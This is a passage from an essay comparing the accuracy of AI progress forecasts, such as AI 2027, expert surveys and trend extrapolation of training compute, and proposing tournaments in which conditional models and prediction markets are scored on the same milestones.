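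The forecasts that people grade are not a fair sample. *AI 2027* gets graded because it was famous. If a hundred people each make a different bold prediction with a 10% chance of coming true, about ten will be right, and people remember those. Grading every prediction in a series avoids this problem. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded all 69 of its predictions for the years after 2018 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. But it grades its own predictions and doesn't give a probability for each. Without those probabilities, readers can't judge its 48% hit rate, which would be poor for safe predictions but excellent for daring ones.

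### Has either kind of forecast done better?

Neither conditional nor market-based forecasts have been shown to be more accurate. The few places where the two overlap give conflicting results, and the comparisons aren't fair. *AI 2027* was close on OpenAI's revenue, while the survey's respondents expected barely half of the actual total for three companies. But *AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and was written with at least two more months of evidence than the respondents had. Both forecasts were too high for SWE-bench Verified.

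The best evidence on accuracy is about inputs. Epoch AI's simple trend extrapolation predicted training costs more accurately than the XPT participants did, and analysts' capex estimates needed enormous corrections. Extending the trend would have been a better way to forecast compute in those years than trusting the XPT panel, but the trend continued throughout that period. If spending fell, forecasters who anticipated the fall would do better, because extrapolating a rising trend cannot predict a decline.

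There is even less evidence on how accurately forecasts predict capability from compute. One group's scenario overestimated the pace of progress in 2025, and its model apparently underestimated it in 2026. No comparable market-based forecast exists for the quantity that the model got wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Adding conditional models to such a tournament, with their code frozen at the start so that anyone could rerun them on the actual inputs, would give the first fair comparison. The 2026 survey described in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* covers some of the right questions, including benchmark scores, revenue and how much AI speeds up research. Its results are due within weeks.
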